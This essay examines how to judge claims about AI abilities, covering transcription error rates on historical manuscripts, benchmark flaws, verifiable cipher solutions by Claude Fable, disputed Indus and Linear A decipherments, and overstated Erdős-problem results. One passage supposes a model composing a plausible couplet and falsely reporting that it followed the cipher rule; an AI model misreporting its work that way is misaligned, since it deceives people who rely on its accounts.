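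Humphries and Leddy measured errors in two ways. The character error rate is the number of characters one would have to add, delete or change to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate is the same calculation with words. When every difference counted, Gemini's character error rate was 1.67% and its word error rate was 4.42%. When punctuation, capital letters and similar ambiguities were left out, the rates fell to 0.69% and 1.33%. In a 2026 follow-up, Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries counted 139 errors other than punctuation and capitals in one transcription of the whole set, or about three per page.

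This is good evidence for a reliability claim about the documents these two historians usually read, but weaker evidence about other documents. Gemini produced almost the same text in all ten runs, which shows that it is consistent, but repeating the runs doesn't increase the sample beyond 50 documents. Humphries also reported the settings that worked best on those documents, so a fresh set might give slightly worse results. He acknowledged that the set was small and entirely in English, and that other people might not get the same performance.

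Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, tested the broader claim. They work for Teklia, a French text-recognition company, and they quote a sentence from Humphries's post as an example of the belief that the problem is solved. They selected 453 images of documents in 29 languages, nearly two-thirds of them handwritten, and gave them to 16 systems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall, but its character error rate on handwriting was 28.5%. *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval scientific manuscripts in Arabic, also found a Gemini model in first place with a high error rate. The results depend heavily on the documents:

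| Test | Documents | Model | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphries | English, 18th and 19th centuries | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7% |
| Boillet and colleagues | English, from a public transcription project | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.3% |
| Boillet and colleagues | Latin books of hours, Middle Ages | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.4% |
| *ATHAAR* | Arabic scientific manuscripts, medieval | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3–21.7% |
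| Boillet and colleagues | Dutch ships' journals, 16th to 18th centuries | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% |
| Boillet and colleagues | German administrative records, 1470–1805 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% |

Part of the gap may come from how the models were prompted and configured. Boillet and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same two-sentence prompt and mostly left the settings at their defaults. Gemini's thinking mode was on, but Humphries had found that less thinking worked better. Even if better settings removed three-quarters of the errors in the German records, about 14% of the characters would still be wrong. The character error rate also rises when a model transcribes columns in the wrong order, even if it reads every word correctly.

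The choice of documents can reverse a ranking. *The new Text Titan I ter and how it compares to ChatGPT*, Noble's comparison for Transkribus, used 2,000 pages from the company's collection. On handwriting, Transkribus's new model had a character error rate of 10.8%, compared with 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general-purpose model tested. Humphries, using his own documents, had found Gemini 2.5 Pro about twice as accurate as Transkribus. Noble works for the company that sells the new model, and counted every refusal to transcribe a page as a complete failure. Both rankings could still be correct for the documents each one used.

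Newer models have not removed the difficulty. RISE includes fifteenth-century German manuscripts from Basel, and by late 2026 the best scores on them were 88.4 out of 100 for Claude Fable 5 and 87.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Yet in a RISE (2026) record from March, Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed one of those pages with a character error rate of 0.9%. If someone posted only that result, it would look like proof that AI could read fifteenth-century German almost flawlessly.

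Medieval English legal records, which are similar to the manor court roll in the invented post, are another intermediate case. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a specialised program got 18% of the words wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's corrections reduced this to 12%, but they made the transcription of one roll worse.

### Old, obscure and hard are different things

Whether a document is old, whether it is little known, whether the task is hard, and whether the model could have seen the answer are separate questions. People who post these results often say that a document is centuries old or little known as if that showed that the task was hard and that the model could not have seen the answer.

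A document's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Gemini made far fewer errors on the medieval books of hours in the table than on the later Dutch ships' journals, probably because the books contain familiar prayers in careful writing. Even an obscure document may be in the training data. Few people have heard of Carroll's letter to Hamilton, but anyone can find a transcription online. A document that no model has seen may still be easy if the writing is neat and the wording conventional.

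Difficulty also differs between people and models. Scrawled handwriting looks hard to a person, but a model may read it well if the sentences are predictable. Humphries explains that models have more trouble with names, dates and sums of money, because the rest of the sentence doesn't indicate whether a bill was for 331 dollars or 339. A neatly written list of payments may therefore be a harder test than an untidy love letter, though less interesting to post about.

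Success on the task may not be evidence of a wider skill. Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test result supports conclusions about the ability it is meant to measure. A model that has memorised a prayer may need only a few legible words to transcribe it perfectly, as with the stock phrases in court rolls. A tester who wants to measure reading has to include text that the model cannot predict.

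### Professional benchmarks have the same faults

A defender of Cohen could reply that professional researchers also draw broad conclusions from convenient samples, and the evidence supports this. As well as contested definitions, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found problems with sampling and statistics in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. In 12.3% of them, all the tasks were chosen because they were easily available, and in another 27.0%, some were. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

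One of their examples is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators described it as useful for studying the "informal reasoning" of models. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but less clearly a test of reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension. Generalising from school problems to reasoning is much like generalising from three letters to handwriting. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, which suggests that contamination has raised their scores.

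When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles for the review, they agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. But the review's general conclusion, that almost every benchmark had at least one weakness, is hard to dispute.

This is a reason to trust benchmarks less, but it doesn't make anecdotes more trustworthy. Benchmarks have one advantage over anecdotes because their creators usually publish the number of tasks, how they chose them and how they scored the answers. This lets outsiders find the faults, as Bean and colleagues did. For example, Boillet and colleagues state that they selected their images by hand to make the set as diverse as possible. A reader can conclude that the 28.5% applies to a deliberately varied mixture, and that someone working with an archive full of Victorian letters should expect a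 much better result. Cohen deserves some of the same credit because he published his images and Gemini's full output, without which Chagué could not have corrected him.

### What an anecdote is good for

A single verified case can refute a claim that something never happens. If a palaeographer says that no model can read a certain script, one correct transcription of an unpublished page disproves the claim. Anecdotes are also an easy way to find things worth testing, as Humphries's experience with a loaf of sugar shows.

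In October 2025 Humphries gave the unreleased Google model a page from the 1758 account book of a merchant in Albany, New York. One line recorded the sale of a loaf of sugar, followed by the figures 145, a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. Humphries had asked for an exact transcription, but the model wrote "14 lb 5 oz" in place of 145. He did the sum and found that this apparent invention was the correct weight, which the clerk had not written out. At 16 pence a pound, the total of 229 pence pays for 14.3125 pounds, or 14 pounds and 5 ounces.

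Humphries called the result the most amazing thing he had seen a language model do. It was weak evidence because it was one line from one run, and he had noticed it only while looking through the output. With so many lines to look at, something was likely to stand out. He tried to repeat the result, but after hundreds of attempts Google's website had not offered him the model again for that page.

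When Google gave him early access to Gemini 3 Pro the following month, he turned the anecdote into a series of tests, which he described in Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test*. With the original prompt, the model now nearly always wrote "14 5", as instructed, so the striking output did not recur. When he wrote a new prompt asking it to interpret the entries, it identified the weight correctly in all 20 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 83% to 100%. The account book was unlikely to have been in the training data, because he had photographed it himself in a museum that had not digitised it.

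The model might still have been repeating a combination of price and total seen in another ledger. To rule this out, Humphries invented a currency with unfamiliar units, and Leddy wrote out a page of six accounts in it, each with an entry missing. They gave the page to three models, 25 times each, and Gemini did far better than the other two. Humphries then gave one of the others, GPT-5.1, the same page as typed text. It worked out the currency and five of the six missing entries, so its poor results had come largely from an inability to read the page rather than to do the arithmetic. It got the sugar entry wrong because it failed to see that the price was per pound.

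Humphries concluded that Gemini behaved as if it had a coherent picture of the eighteenth-century world, though he admitted that his sample was very small. That conclusion goes well beyond the results, because all 20 successful runs used the same page. The runs do show that Gemini could reliably interpret that page, which the original anecdote did not.

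## When a non-specialist can tell that an answer is right

Humphries needed only arithmetic to confirm the weight of the sugar loaf, and anyone who can divide can repeat his check. Most of the other answers described so far can't be checked this way, including the explanation of why somebody drew four circles in a copy of the Nuremberg Chronicle.

A non-specialist can check an answer if a fixed rule leads to it from the problem, so that anyone who follows the rule gets the same result. The solver must also have had few choices that could be adjusted until the answer looked right, such as Gemini's readings of the numerals in the Chronicle. Finally, the answer must be very unlikely to arise by chance.

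### Answers that a computer can check

For some tasks, hardly anyone could dispute whether an answer is right. Suppose a museum owns a 1980s computer that still prints tide tables, and a volunteer asks a language model to rewrite the program for a modern machine. The volunteer can run both programs on the same dates and compare the output character by character. One wrong digit shows that the new program is faulty, and the volunteer can find it without understanding tides or code.

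The volunteer should use dates that the model has not seen, because a model given a sample of the old output could write a program that stores it. Even a thousand matching tables don't guarantee that the next one will match. The two programs might agree on every date in an ordinary year but treat leap years differently.

Some mathematical answers can be checked in the same way. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. The problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points. Three one-way links leave each point, one along each of the cube's three directions. Each link goes one step, and a link that leaves one side of the cube comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the links into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once.

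When m is 3, the cube has 27 points and 81 links, so a patient person can trace all three trips with a pencil. A short program can check larger cubes, and Claude's method passed for every odd m from 3 to 101. Those tests could not show that the method works for every odd m, which took a proof that Knuth supplied. A non-specialist can't check a proof as easily as a list of points unless somebody writes it in a form that a computer can verify.

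### How long a message has to be

A non-specialist can also tell that the solution to a cipher is right from the solution alone, provided the message is long enough. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter with another and keeps the same replacements throughout. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A three-letter message could stand for CAT, DOG or hundreds of other words, and the reader would have no way to tell from the cipher which was right.

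In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how long a message must be before only one solution is likely to make sense. He called this length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one key out of 26! takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits. D is the redundancy of the language, which measures how far its patterns restrict each letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English letters are much easier to predict, since U nearly always follows Q and E often follows TH, so each carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference is 3.2 bits per letter, which gives

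U ≈ 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Each additional letter divides the number of wrong keys that still give readable English by about nine, because 2^3.2 ≈ 9. With ten letters, roughly 10¹⁷ wrong keys would still work. With 28, fewer than one should, and with 40, the chance that even one would is about one in a trillion. These figures are averages for ordinary prose. Short messages, odd spelling and lists of names have less redundancy, so a careful solver wants well over 28 letters.

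The formula also assumes that the solver knows the language and the type of cipher. If not, those are free choices too, and choosing among k equally plausible options adds log₂ k bits to H(K). One choice among a thousand types of cipher adds only 10 bits, which lengthens the required text by about three letters. A choice repeated at every letter matters far more. Someone who can pick from nine letters at each position has used up the whole 3.2 bits, and can find a readable message in almost any text, however long.

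The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman applied similar standards to supposed hidden messages in Shakespeare in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). They required a solution to make sense in its language and to follow from the system without guesswork, so that another person would arrive at the same text. One enthusiast's method was so loose that the Friedmans used it to extract a message naming Theodore Roosevelt as the true author of a play. The joke served as a control test, which runs the same procedure where it should fail. Because the method produced a message there too, the enthusiast's own results were not evidence of a hidden message.

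Some ciphers are too short for anyone to confirm a solution. In 1970 the Zodiac killer, who murdered several people in California, sent a newspaper 13 symbols after the words "My name is". People have since found many names that fit. One of them may be correct, but nobody can tell which from the cipher alone.

### Urquhart's Cyphral Distich

The Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, best known for translating Rabelais, ended his *Logopandecteision* (1653) with a puzzle he called the Cyphral Distich. It consists of 64 numbers in two rows of 32 (a distich is a two-line poem). Klaus Schmeh, who researches historical ciphers, included it in ScienceBlogs' *The Top 50 Unsolved Encrypted Messages* (2017).

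Geby Jaff asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 to find an unsolved cipher and solve it. Fable chose the Cyphral Distich and reached the answer after 44 minutes, without further help from Jaff. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, announced the solution on 31 August 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026).

Just before the cipher, Urquhart had printed 32 paragraphs called Proquiritations, most of which express a wish. Fable noticed that each row of the cipher also has 32 numbers, and that an accompanying poem promises readers their "own heart's wishes". The rule it found is to go to the i-th paragraph for the i-th number in a row, count that many words, and write down the first letter of the word. The first four paragraphs give these letters:

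| Paragraph | First row | Letter | Second row | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | word 5 | O | word 25 | M |
| 2 | word 3 | G | word 15 | A |
| 3 | word 27 | O | word 13 | K |
| 4 | word 38 | D | word 6 | E |

By the end of the 32nd paragraph, the first row has spelled "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The second has spelled "Make him the supreme ruler of this land". Urquhart was a committed Royalist, and England had no king in 1653, so he had good reason to hide such a prayer.

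At a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, the chance that a wrong rule would produce a readable text of 64 letters is about 2^−205, or less than one in 10⁶¹. That calculation treats all letters as equally likely, although many English words begin with T and few with E, and it uses a redundancy suited to longer texts in modern spelling. With only 2 bits per letter, the chance is still about one in 10³⁸. If Fable had also tried a trillion different rules before finding this one, the chance that any of them would produce a readable text by accident would be about one in 10²⁶. These estimates are low even without counting the fact that the couplet rhymes and suits its author's politics.

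The letters do have to be right, because a language model could easily compose a Royalist couplet of the right length and falsely report that it had followed the rule. Anyone can check this by counting words on the pages Jaff cites, 412–417 of the 1834 edition of Urquhart's works. As a control, a sceptic could also apply each number to the following paragraph, which should produce nonsense.

A reader without the book can still make a weaker check. If Urquhart usually took the first suitable word in a paragraph, common initials should have low numbers and rare ones high numbers. T is the most common first letter in English, and the three Ts in the couplet have the numbers 1, 1 and 5, while the two Ks have 13 and 70. In four of the paragraphs, both rows need the same letter, and each time the second row has the higher number, as one would expect if Urquhart had already used the first suitable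 word and moved on to another. Chance alone would produce this pattern one time in sixteen, so it adds only a little to the case.

Jaff reported one free choice, which was to count the Latin phrase "hinc inde" as a single word, because otherwise the position for one number is off by one. Choosing between two counts removes one bit from the 205. Even if every number could have been off by a word in either direction, the three options at each position would remove about 101 bits and leave more than 100.

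David Oranchak, one of the three people who solved a longer Zodiac cipher in 2020, made a video that goes through the steps of checking Fable's work. He announced it on 7 November in the comments on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, and wrote that the solutions appear to be correct. An earlier commenter had linked to a file labelled a refutation of the Distich solution. Readers can do the counting themselves, so they don't have to decide which of the two to trust.

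The solution supports the claim that Fable could solve this cipher, but it is little evidence of how often Fable would solve others. Jaff had spent months trying to get models to solve an important cipher, and no other leading model had produced a verified solution. The post doesn't give the number of attempts, but this hardly weakens the claim about this cipher, because a readable 64-letter message would be unlikely to appear by chance in any realistic number of attempts.

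The choice of cipher also limits what the result shows. Jaff told Fable to avoid ciphers that might have many plausible answers, and ruled out the hardest ones, such as the unsolved part of the Kryptos sculpture at the CIA. Jaff also encouraged Fable by having it read about its own successes in mathematics. These were sensible ways to draw out Fable's abilities, and the result was convincing because the cipher had a checkable answer. But Fable chose from a group of problems that Jaff expected to be manageable. Jaff thought that other models might have solved this one too, because the clue was simple, and gave Fable most credit for noticing that the cipher was unusually tractable.

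### The longer cipher and the early copies

Fable also worked on the Cyphral Octastich, an eight-line poem from Urquhart's *The Jewel* (1652). Including a short closing line, it has 285 numbers. The rule is the same except that the numbers refer to pages of the book instead of paragraphs. The result is another prayer for Charles II, ending in "Amen, so be it", but Fable could not make sense of nine letters.

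This solution has more discrepancies. According to Fable's report, which Jaff reproduces, 231 of 275 readable positions fit exactly, and each of those numbers points to the first word on its page with the required initial. The other 44 are off by one to three words, for reasons such as hyphens and an untranscribed Greek phrase. If the solver could have shifted every number by up to three words in either direction, the seven options per position would have used up 2.8 of the 3.2 bits. But most of the numbers needed no shift. If the poem had nothing to do with the numbers, only about one position in twenty would fit exactly, or about 14 in all.

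Fable also had to assume that Urquhart used one page twice, so that everything from the 159th number onwards moves back by a page. This assumption leaves little room to force a fit, because one starting point for the shift has to work for the whole second half of the poem. The repeated page also explains how 285 numbers can fit a book of 284 numbered pages.

The nine unreadable letters come out as CONERTHTO, between "and" and "this usurp'd authoritie". An anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog suggested that Conerth was a variant of a family name. "Contrar to", an old Scots form of "contrary to", would fit the sense better and matches six of the nine letters. But anyone who accepts unrecorded names, or three corrections in nine letters, can explain almost any gap of that length. Fable tried several explanations and then reported the gap as unsolved, which makes the rest of its solution easier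 to believe.

Another commenter, kjfriedo, obtained scans of the 1652 copy at the University of Glasgow and checked the hardest stretch. kjfriedo got the same nine letters, and the next few positions supported the one-page shift, although one of them depended on how to count a word split between two lines. The page numbers in that copy are continuous there, so a missing or duplicated page can't explain the shift. By 10 September kjfriedo had not yet checked all 285 positions against the scans.

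The origin of the ciphers is harder to establish. Oranchak wrote that he had traced the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 edition of *The Jewel*. The National Library of Scotland's catalogue describes the 1834 volume, *The works of Sir Thomas Urquhart of Cromarty, knight*, as reprinted from the original editions, but doesn't show which originals had the cipher. According to kjfriedo, the British Library's copy of the 1653 book lacks the Distich, while a copy at the National Library of Scotland has it. In the Glasgow copy of *The Jewel*, the pages with the Octastich are part of the original volume.

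A non-specialist can be confident that the solution is right without knowing who hid the message or when. A decoded message proves that whoever wrote the cipher used the book as its key, but in principle that could have been a later editor. Counting words can't rule this out, so specialists in early printed books have to examine the surviving copies and decide whether a page is original, a later insertion or a replacement, and whether the printer changed the book while producing it.

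### The Indus script

The people of the Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, left inscriptions on stone seals about four thousand years ago. Nobody knows what language they spoke, and archaeologists have found no inscription with a translation beside it. A typical text has about five signs. Some researchers doubt that the signs are writing. Indian officials have offered $1 million for a convincing decipherment.

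On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he had deciphered the Indus script with Claude. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) reports that he and his collaborator say they can read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

Raj began by asking Claude to decipher the script. Claude answered that it was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone, the inscription in Greek and Egyptian that gave scholars a way into hieroglyphs. Raj pointed out that scholars had deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, without one, and set out to imitate their method. The resulting procedure has several steps:

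1. Assume that most signs stand for whole words, and that many of the seals contain names and titles.
2. Divide each inscription into an opener, a middle, a count and a closer.
3. Decide what each sign is a picture of, such as a fish.
4. Translate the pictures into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and see which language has personal names that fit the seals best.
5. Scramble the signs and repeat the procedure as a control.

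Raj reported that Tamil fitted best. The study's claimed readings cover 150 signs, which together account for 86% of the legible signs on the seals. That figure measures how much of the text the method can interpret, not how much it interprets correctly, and a looser method will usually cover more of the text.

The procedure leaves the solver with many choices. A picture of a fish could mean a fish, a fisherman, food or a god. In older theories it could also mean a star, because the Tamil words for "fish" and "star" sound alike. If each sign had ten plausible meanings, an inscription of five signs would have 100,000 possible readings in one language. Requiring each sign to keep the same meaning from seal to seal rules out some readings, but it does little to restrict signs that rarely occur.

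Names make the problem worse because they have little redundancy. Grammar rules out most combinations of words in a sentence, but parents can combine almost any two words into a name, such as "Wolfgang", from the German words for wolf and journey. D in Shannon's formula is then close to zero, so more than one solution may still fit even a very large number of inscriptions.

Raj was right to include a control, but scrambling the signs mainly tests whether their order matters. Researchers had known for decades that it does, because some signs tend to appear at one end of an inscription. Scrambling destroys that pattern whatever the language was. Even a wrong translation would do worse on scrambled seals if it labelled one group of signs "opener" and another "closer". A control for the Tamil claim has to leave the seals unchanged and try a different language.

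Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, put Japanese through Raj's code and got a reading of the same seal, although no serious theory connects the Indus civilisation with Japan and the earliest Japanese texts are more than two thousand years later. He suspected that a user could produce good results by picking names that are easy to match with pictures, and concluded that "the Indus script has not been cracked".

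The test shows that a reading from the procedure is weak evidence that the language is right. If an unrelated language also gives readings, the likelihood ratio for any one reading is close to 1. This would be true even if every Tamil word in Raj's list were genuine and every name were ancient.

Garlapati's result doesn't rule out a language related to Tamil. Many scholars already favour an early language from the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil, for reasons that don't depend on Raj's code. Raj also claims that Tamil fits better than the alternatives, and a Japanese reading of one seal doesn't show that Japanese would fit as well as Tamil across hundreds of seals.

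The dispute is less than two weeks old. To test the comparison, someone would have to fix the meanings of the signs before looking at any language, then score perhaps a dozen languages on the same seals, using lists of names of equal length. Raj's claim would be much stronger if Tamil scored far above Japanese, Finnish and Quechua, but would have little support if several unrelated languages scored about as well as Tamil. Raj and Garlapati could run this test without being able to read an Indus seal, though they would need specialists in each language to prepare the lists.

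Earlier proposed solutions to the Indus script contradict each other. *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (yajnadevam, 2024) treats the inscriptions as one large cryptogram of the kind Shannon described, and reads them as grammatically correct Sanskrit. That reading and Raj's can't both be right. Citing Shannon can make a solution sound more certain than it is. Under his formula, a key counts as wrong only if it produces nonsense, so the formula helps rule out false solutions if the solver insists on fluent text, but not if the solver accepts any string of real words.

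In *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, a contributor to a mailing list for scholars of India proposed a way to test whether a supposed decipherment of the seals produces real Sanskrit. Earlier Sanskrit "decipherments", the contributor observed, consist of genuine words in very strange combinations. If the output is Sanskrit, a program that analyses Sanskrit grammar should be able to parse it. The contributor therefore ran the supposed translations through such a program, along with control texts in real Sanskrit and in unrelated languages, but warned that the test was not thorough enough to publish. A test with controls like these could expose a bad decipherment even if nobody knows what the seals mean.

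Solvers can also choose which signs to count as the same. The seals have hundreds of distinct signs, but an alphabet needs only a few dozen. Sinha and Ashraf (2025) criticise solvers who go to "absurd lengths" to reduce the hundreds to combinations of a few dozen. Each time a solver declares that two different shapes are one letter, the text becomes easier to fit to a language. Raj avoids this problem by treating signs as words, but he then has to choose a meaning for each one.

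### Linear A

Raj took the decipherment of Linear B as his model, but his claim still lacks the kind of test that supported that decipherment. The British architect Michael Ventris worked out in 1952 that the language was Greek. The following year, the archaeologist Carl Blegen applied Ventris's sound values to a tablet Ventris had never seen. They gave the Greek word for "tripod" beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron, and words for "four-handled" and "three-handled" beside drawings of pots with those numbers of handles. A person with no Greek can understand why this was so persuasive, because the words matched the drawings and Ventris could not have adjusted his values to fit the tablet.

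Linear A, a Cretan script related to Linear B but older, is still undeciphered. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, said he had deciphered it and that its language was an extinct Semitic one related to Hebrew. *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026), by a writer who knows him socially, describes his work.

Di Mino studied a Linear A prayer formula found at several Cretan sanctuaries. Linear A shares about 60 signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess the sounds of much of the formula, but not its meaning. In one version the first word is A-TA-I-*301-WA-JA, where *301 is the catalogue number of a sign that Linear B lacks. Di Mino gave that sign the sound "na". This produced the consonants N-W-Y, which in Semitic languages form a root meaning "to dwell". Building on this, he proposed readings for 40 signs and English translations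 of 408 words.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a much smaller role than a headline about AI and Linear A might suggest. Di Mino used it to write programs that searched and organised digital copies of the inscriptions, so that he could test ideas faster. The idea of the Semitic root was his own. An article by a doctoral student in computing, first published in The Conversation and reprinted by Stuff, was corrected to make this clear. If Di Mino is right, he will have made a great discovery with the help of good software, but that would not show that Claude can decipher a lost script.

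Di Mino also has a lot of freedom in fitting translations to the text. The surviving Linear A inscriptions total about 7,500 characters, according to Stuff, and almost any theory will match so little text in scattered places. His 408 translations average about one for every 18 characters. Many of the inscriptions are inventories, which contain little grammar that could prove a translation wrong.

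Semitic roots are also easy to match by accident. Most consist of three consonants, and the vowels vary with the grammar. Linear B, the source of the assumed sounds, doesn't distinguish between some consonants, such as L and R. Suppose a solver can read each consonant in three ways, which gives 27 candidate roots for a word, and that one in ten possible roots exists. The chance that at least one candidate is a real root is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. If the solver finds no match in one Semitic language, they can try another, and a root often has several meanings to choose from.

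For this reason, historical linguists don't accept a list of similar words as proof that two languages are related. They look for regular sound correspondences, in which a sound in one language matches a particular sound in the other across many words. Three Semitic languages provide an example:

| Meaning | Hebrew | Aramaic | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | shalosh | tlata | thalatha |
| ox | shor | tora | thawr |
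| garlic | shum | tuma | thum |

Some related words start with *sh* in Hebrew, *t* in Aramaic and *th* in Arabic. They don't have to look alike, but the differences between them must follow a rule. Accidental resemblances don't form such patterns. For example, English "much" and Spanish "mucho" have the same meaning and nearly the same form but separate origins. A rule also limits choices, because a solver who matches *sh* to *t* in one word must do the same in the next, even where it spoils a good translation.

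Di Mino would therefore strengthen his case by stating his rules and showing how many of the 408 words follow them. As a control, he could try to build a similar list from an unrelated language with the same effort. A reader can already question his reading of *301 as NA. The inscription that AI Clambake prints contains the ordinary sign for NA four times, and it is unclear why the scribe would have used a second sign for the same syllable in the same sentence. There may be a good explanation, since some scripts have several signs for similar sounds, but his reading depends on there being one.

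Di Mino's proposals for Linear B are easier to test. He says his work also supplies the sounds of five Linear B signs that nobody had been able to read. Scholars can read most of Linear B as Greek, so they can check whether his values turn unexplained spellings into known Greek words or place names. If they do, this could support his work as Blegen's tablet supported Ventris's, although only people who know early Greek could judge the result. On 16 June, linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his claims.

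The three claims compare as follows:

| | Cyphral Distich | Indus script | Linear A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choices | Very few: one rule and one doubtful word count | Many: the meanings of 150 signs, the names and the division of each seal | Many: the sounds of 40 signs and the meanings of 408 words |
| Controls | Easy to run, by taking each number to the wrong paragraph | Scrambling tested only the order of the signs; Japanese also gave a reading | None reported; five Linear B signs offer a possible test |
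| What a non-specialist can check | The whole solution, by counting words in the 1834 edition | Whether the method also "reads" unrelated languages | Whether the proposed rules are consistent |
| What needs experts | Which early copies contain the cipher | The sign meanings, the word lists and the names | The sound correspondences and the Linear B readings |

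## Why a correct answer may not be a significant one

By counting words in an 1834 book, anyone can confirm that Claude Fable solved Urquhart's Cyphral Distich. Counting won't show whether someone had solved it earlier, how many good codebreakers had tried, or whether the answer matters to people who study Urquhart. Those questions correspond to the three parts of a significance claim:

- Novelty means that nobody had the result before.
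- Difficulty means that able people tried to get the result and failed.
- Importance means that other work depends on the result, or will.

A correct answer can be new, difficult or important without being all three. The product of two random 100-digit numbers is almost certainly new, because nobody has had a reason to multiply that pair, but it is neither difficult nor important. Strong players can spend years failing to solve a chess problem whose solution leads to nothing else. A model that proves Pythagoras's theorem has proved something important, but people have known it for more than two thousand years.

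Novelty, difficulty and importance also take different knowledge to judge. To judge novelty, a person has to know the literature, including papers that use other words for the same thing. Difficulty is harder to look up because people rarely publish their failures, so it helps to know who worked on the problem, for how long and with what methods. To judge importance, a person has to know what other researchers could do with the result, which may take those researchers years to find out.

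People who post results from AI often write that a problem had been "unsolved for decades". The phrase sounds like evidence that the solution is new and that the problem was difficult and important, but it doesn't establish any of these. An obscure paper may already contain the solution. Nobody may have tried very hard to find one, since mathematicians pose far more questions than they have time to answer. If a problem stayed open for sixty years because nobody cared about it, its age is a sign that it is unimportant.

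### Ten "open" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Many are short enough to paste into a chatbot, and the site marks which are open, so the problems attract amateurs as well as AI companies.

In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven more. The technology news site The Decoder reported that he described the problems as "open for decades" and that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed. Weil later withdrew his claim.

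The word "found" made the confusion worse, because a person can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up. The claim failed because the solutions weren't new, regardless of whether they were correct, so GPT-5's success was no evidence that it could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Weil had treated a label on a list as if it recorded a thorough search, but one person can't know everything published about a thousand problems.

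Finding forgotten papers is still a capability, because the relevant work may be scattered across several fields and may never mention Erdős or use his terms. A model then has to recognise that a theorem answers a question stated in different terms, which a keyword search can't do. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who tracks AI's contributions to Erdős problems, thought at the time that AI could help mathematicians most immediately with tedious work of this kind. If Weil had written that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom believed were open, the claim would have been true and still impressive. It would also have been easier to check than ten new proofs, because anyone could have looked up the papers.

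### Degrees of novelty

Many results are partly new. Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science at Dartmouth College, used Gemini 3 Pro to complete the solution of Erdős problem 659. The problem asks for a set of points on a flat surface with relatively few different distances between them, where any four of the points must have at least three. A square is one of six four-point shapes that break this condition, because its corners have only two distances between them, the side and the diagonal. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*, earlier work had proposed a suitable grid of points and shown that it contained none of the first five shapes. Gemini's solution ruled out the sixth.

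Tao and other reviewers accepted that this last step was new, but noted that Gemini may have drawn on the earlier attempts. The result is little evidence of how hard the problem was, because Grayzel had deliberately chosen one that few people had worked on. He eventually traced its source to the back pages of a book in the college library. Peter Winkler, one of two Dartmouth professors to whom he showed the solution, said that Grayzel had chosen "wisely". Choosing a neglected problem is a sensible way to do research, but someone who read only that AI had solved an old Erdős problem might imagine decades of failed attempts.

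A new theorem can also be proved with existing ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra and wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes what specialists found in the proofs. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Its proof relied on an argument that Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another result answered an old question about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, by showing that simpler groups cannot always approximate a group in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

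Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at the University of Cambridge, thought that the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas but that its publicity had left them out. OpenAI corrected the sentence about the lack of progress and said it would make small updates to the paper.

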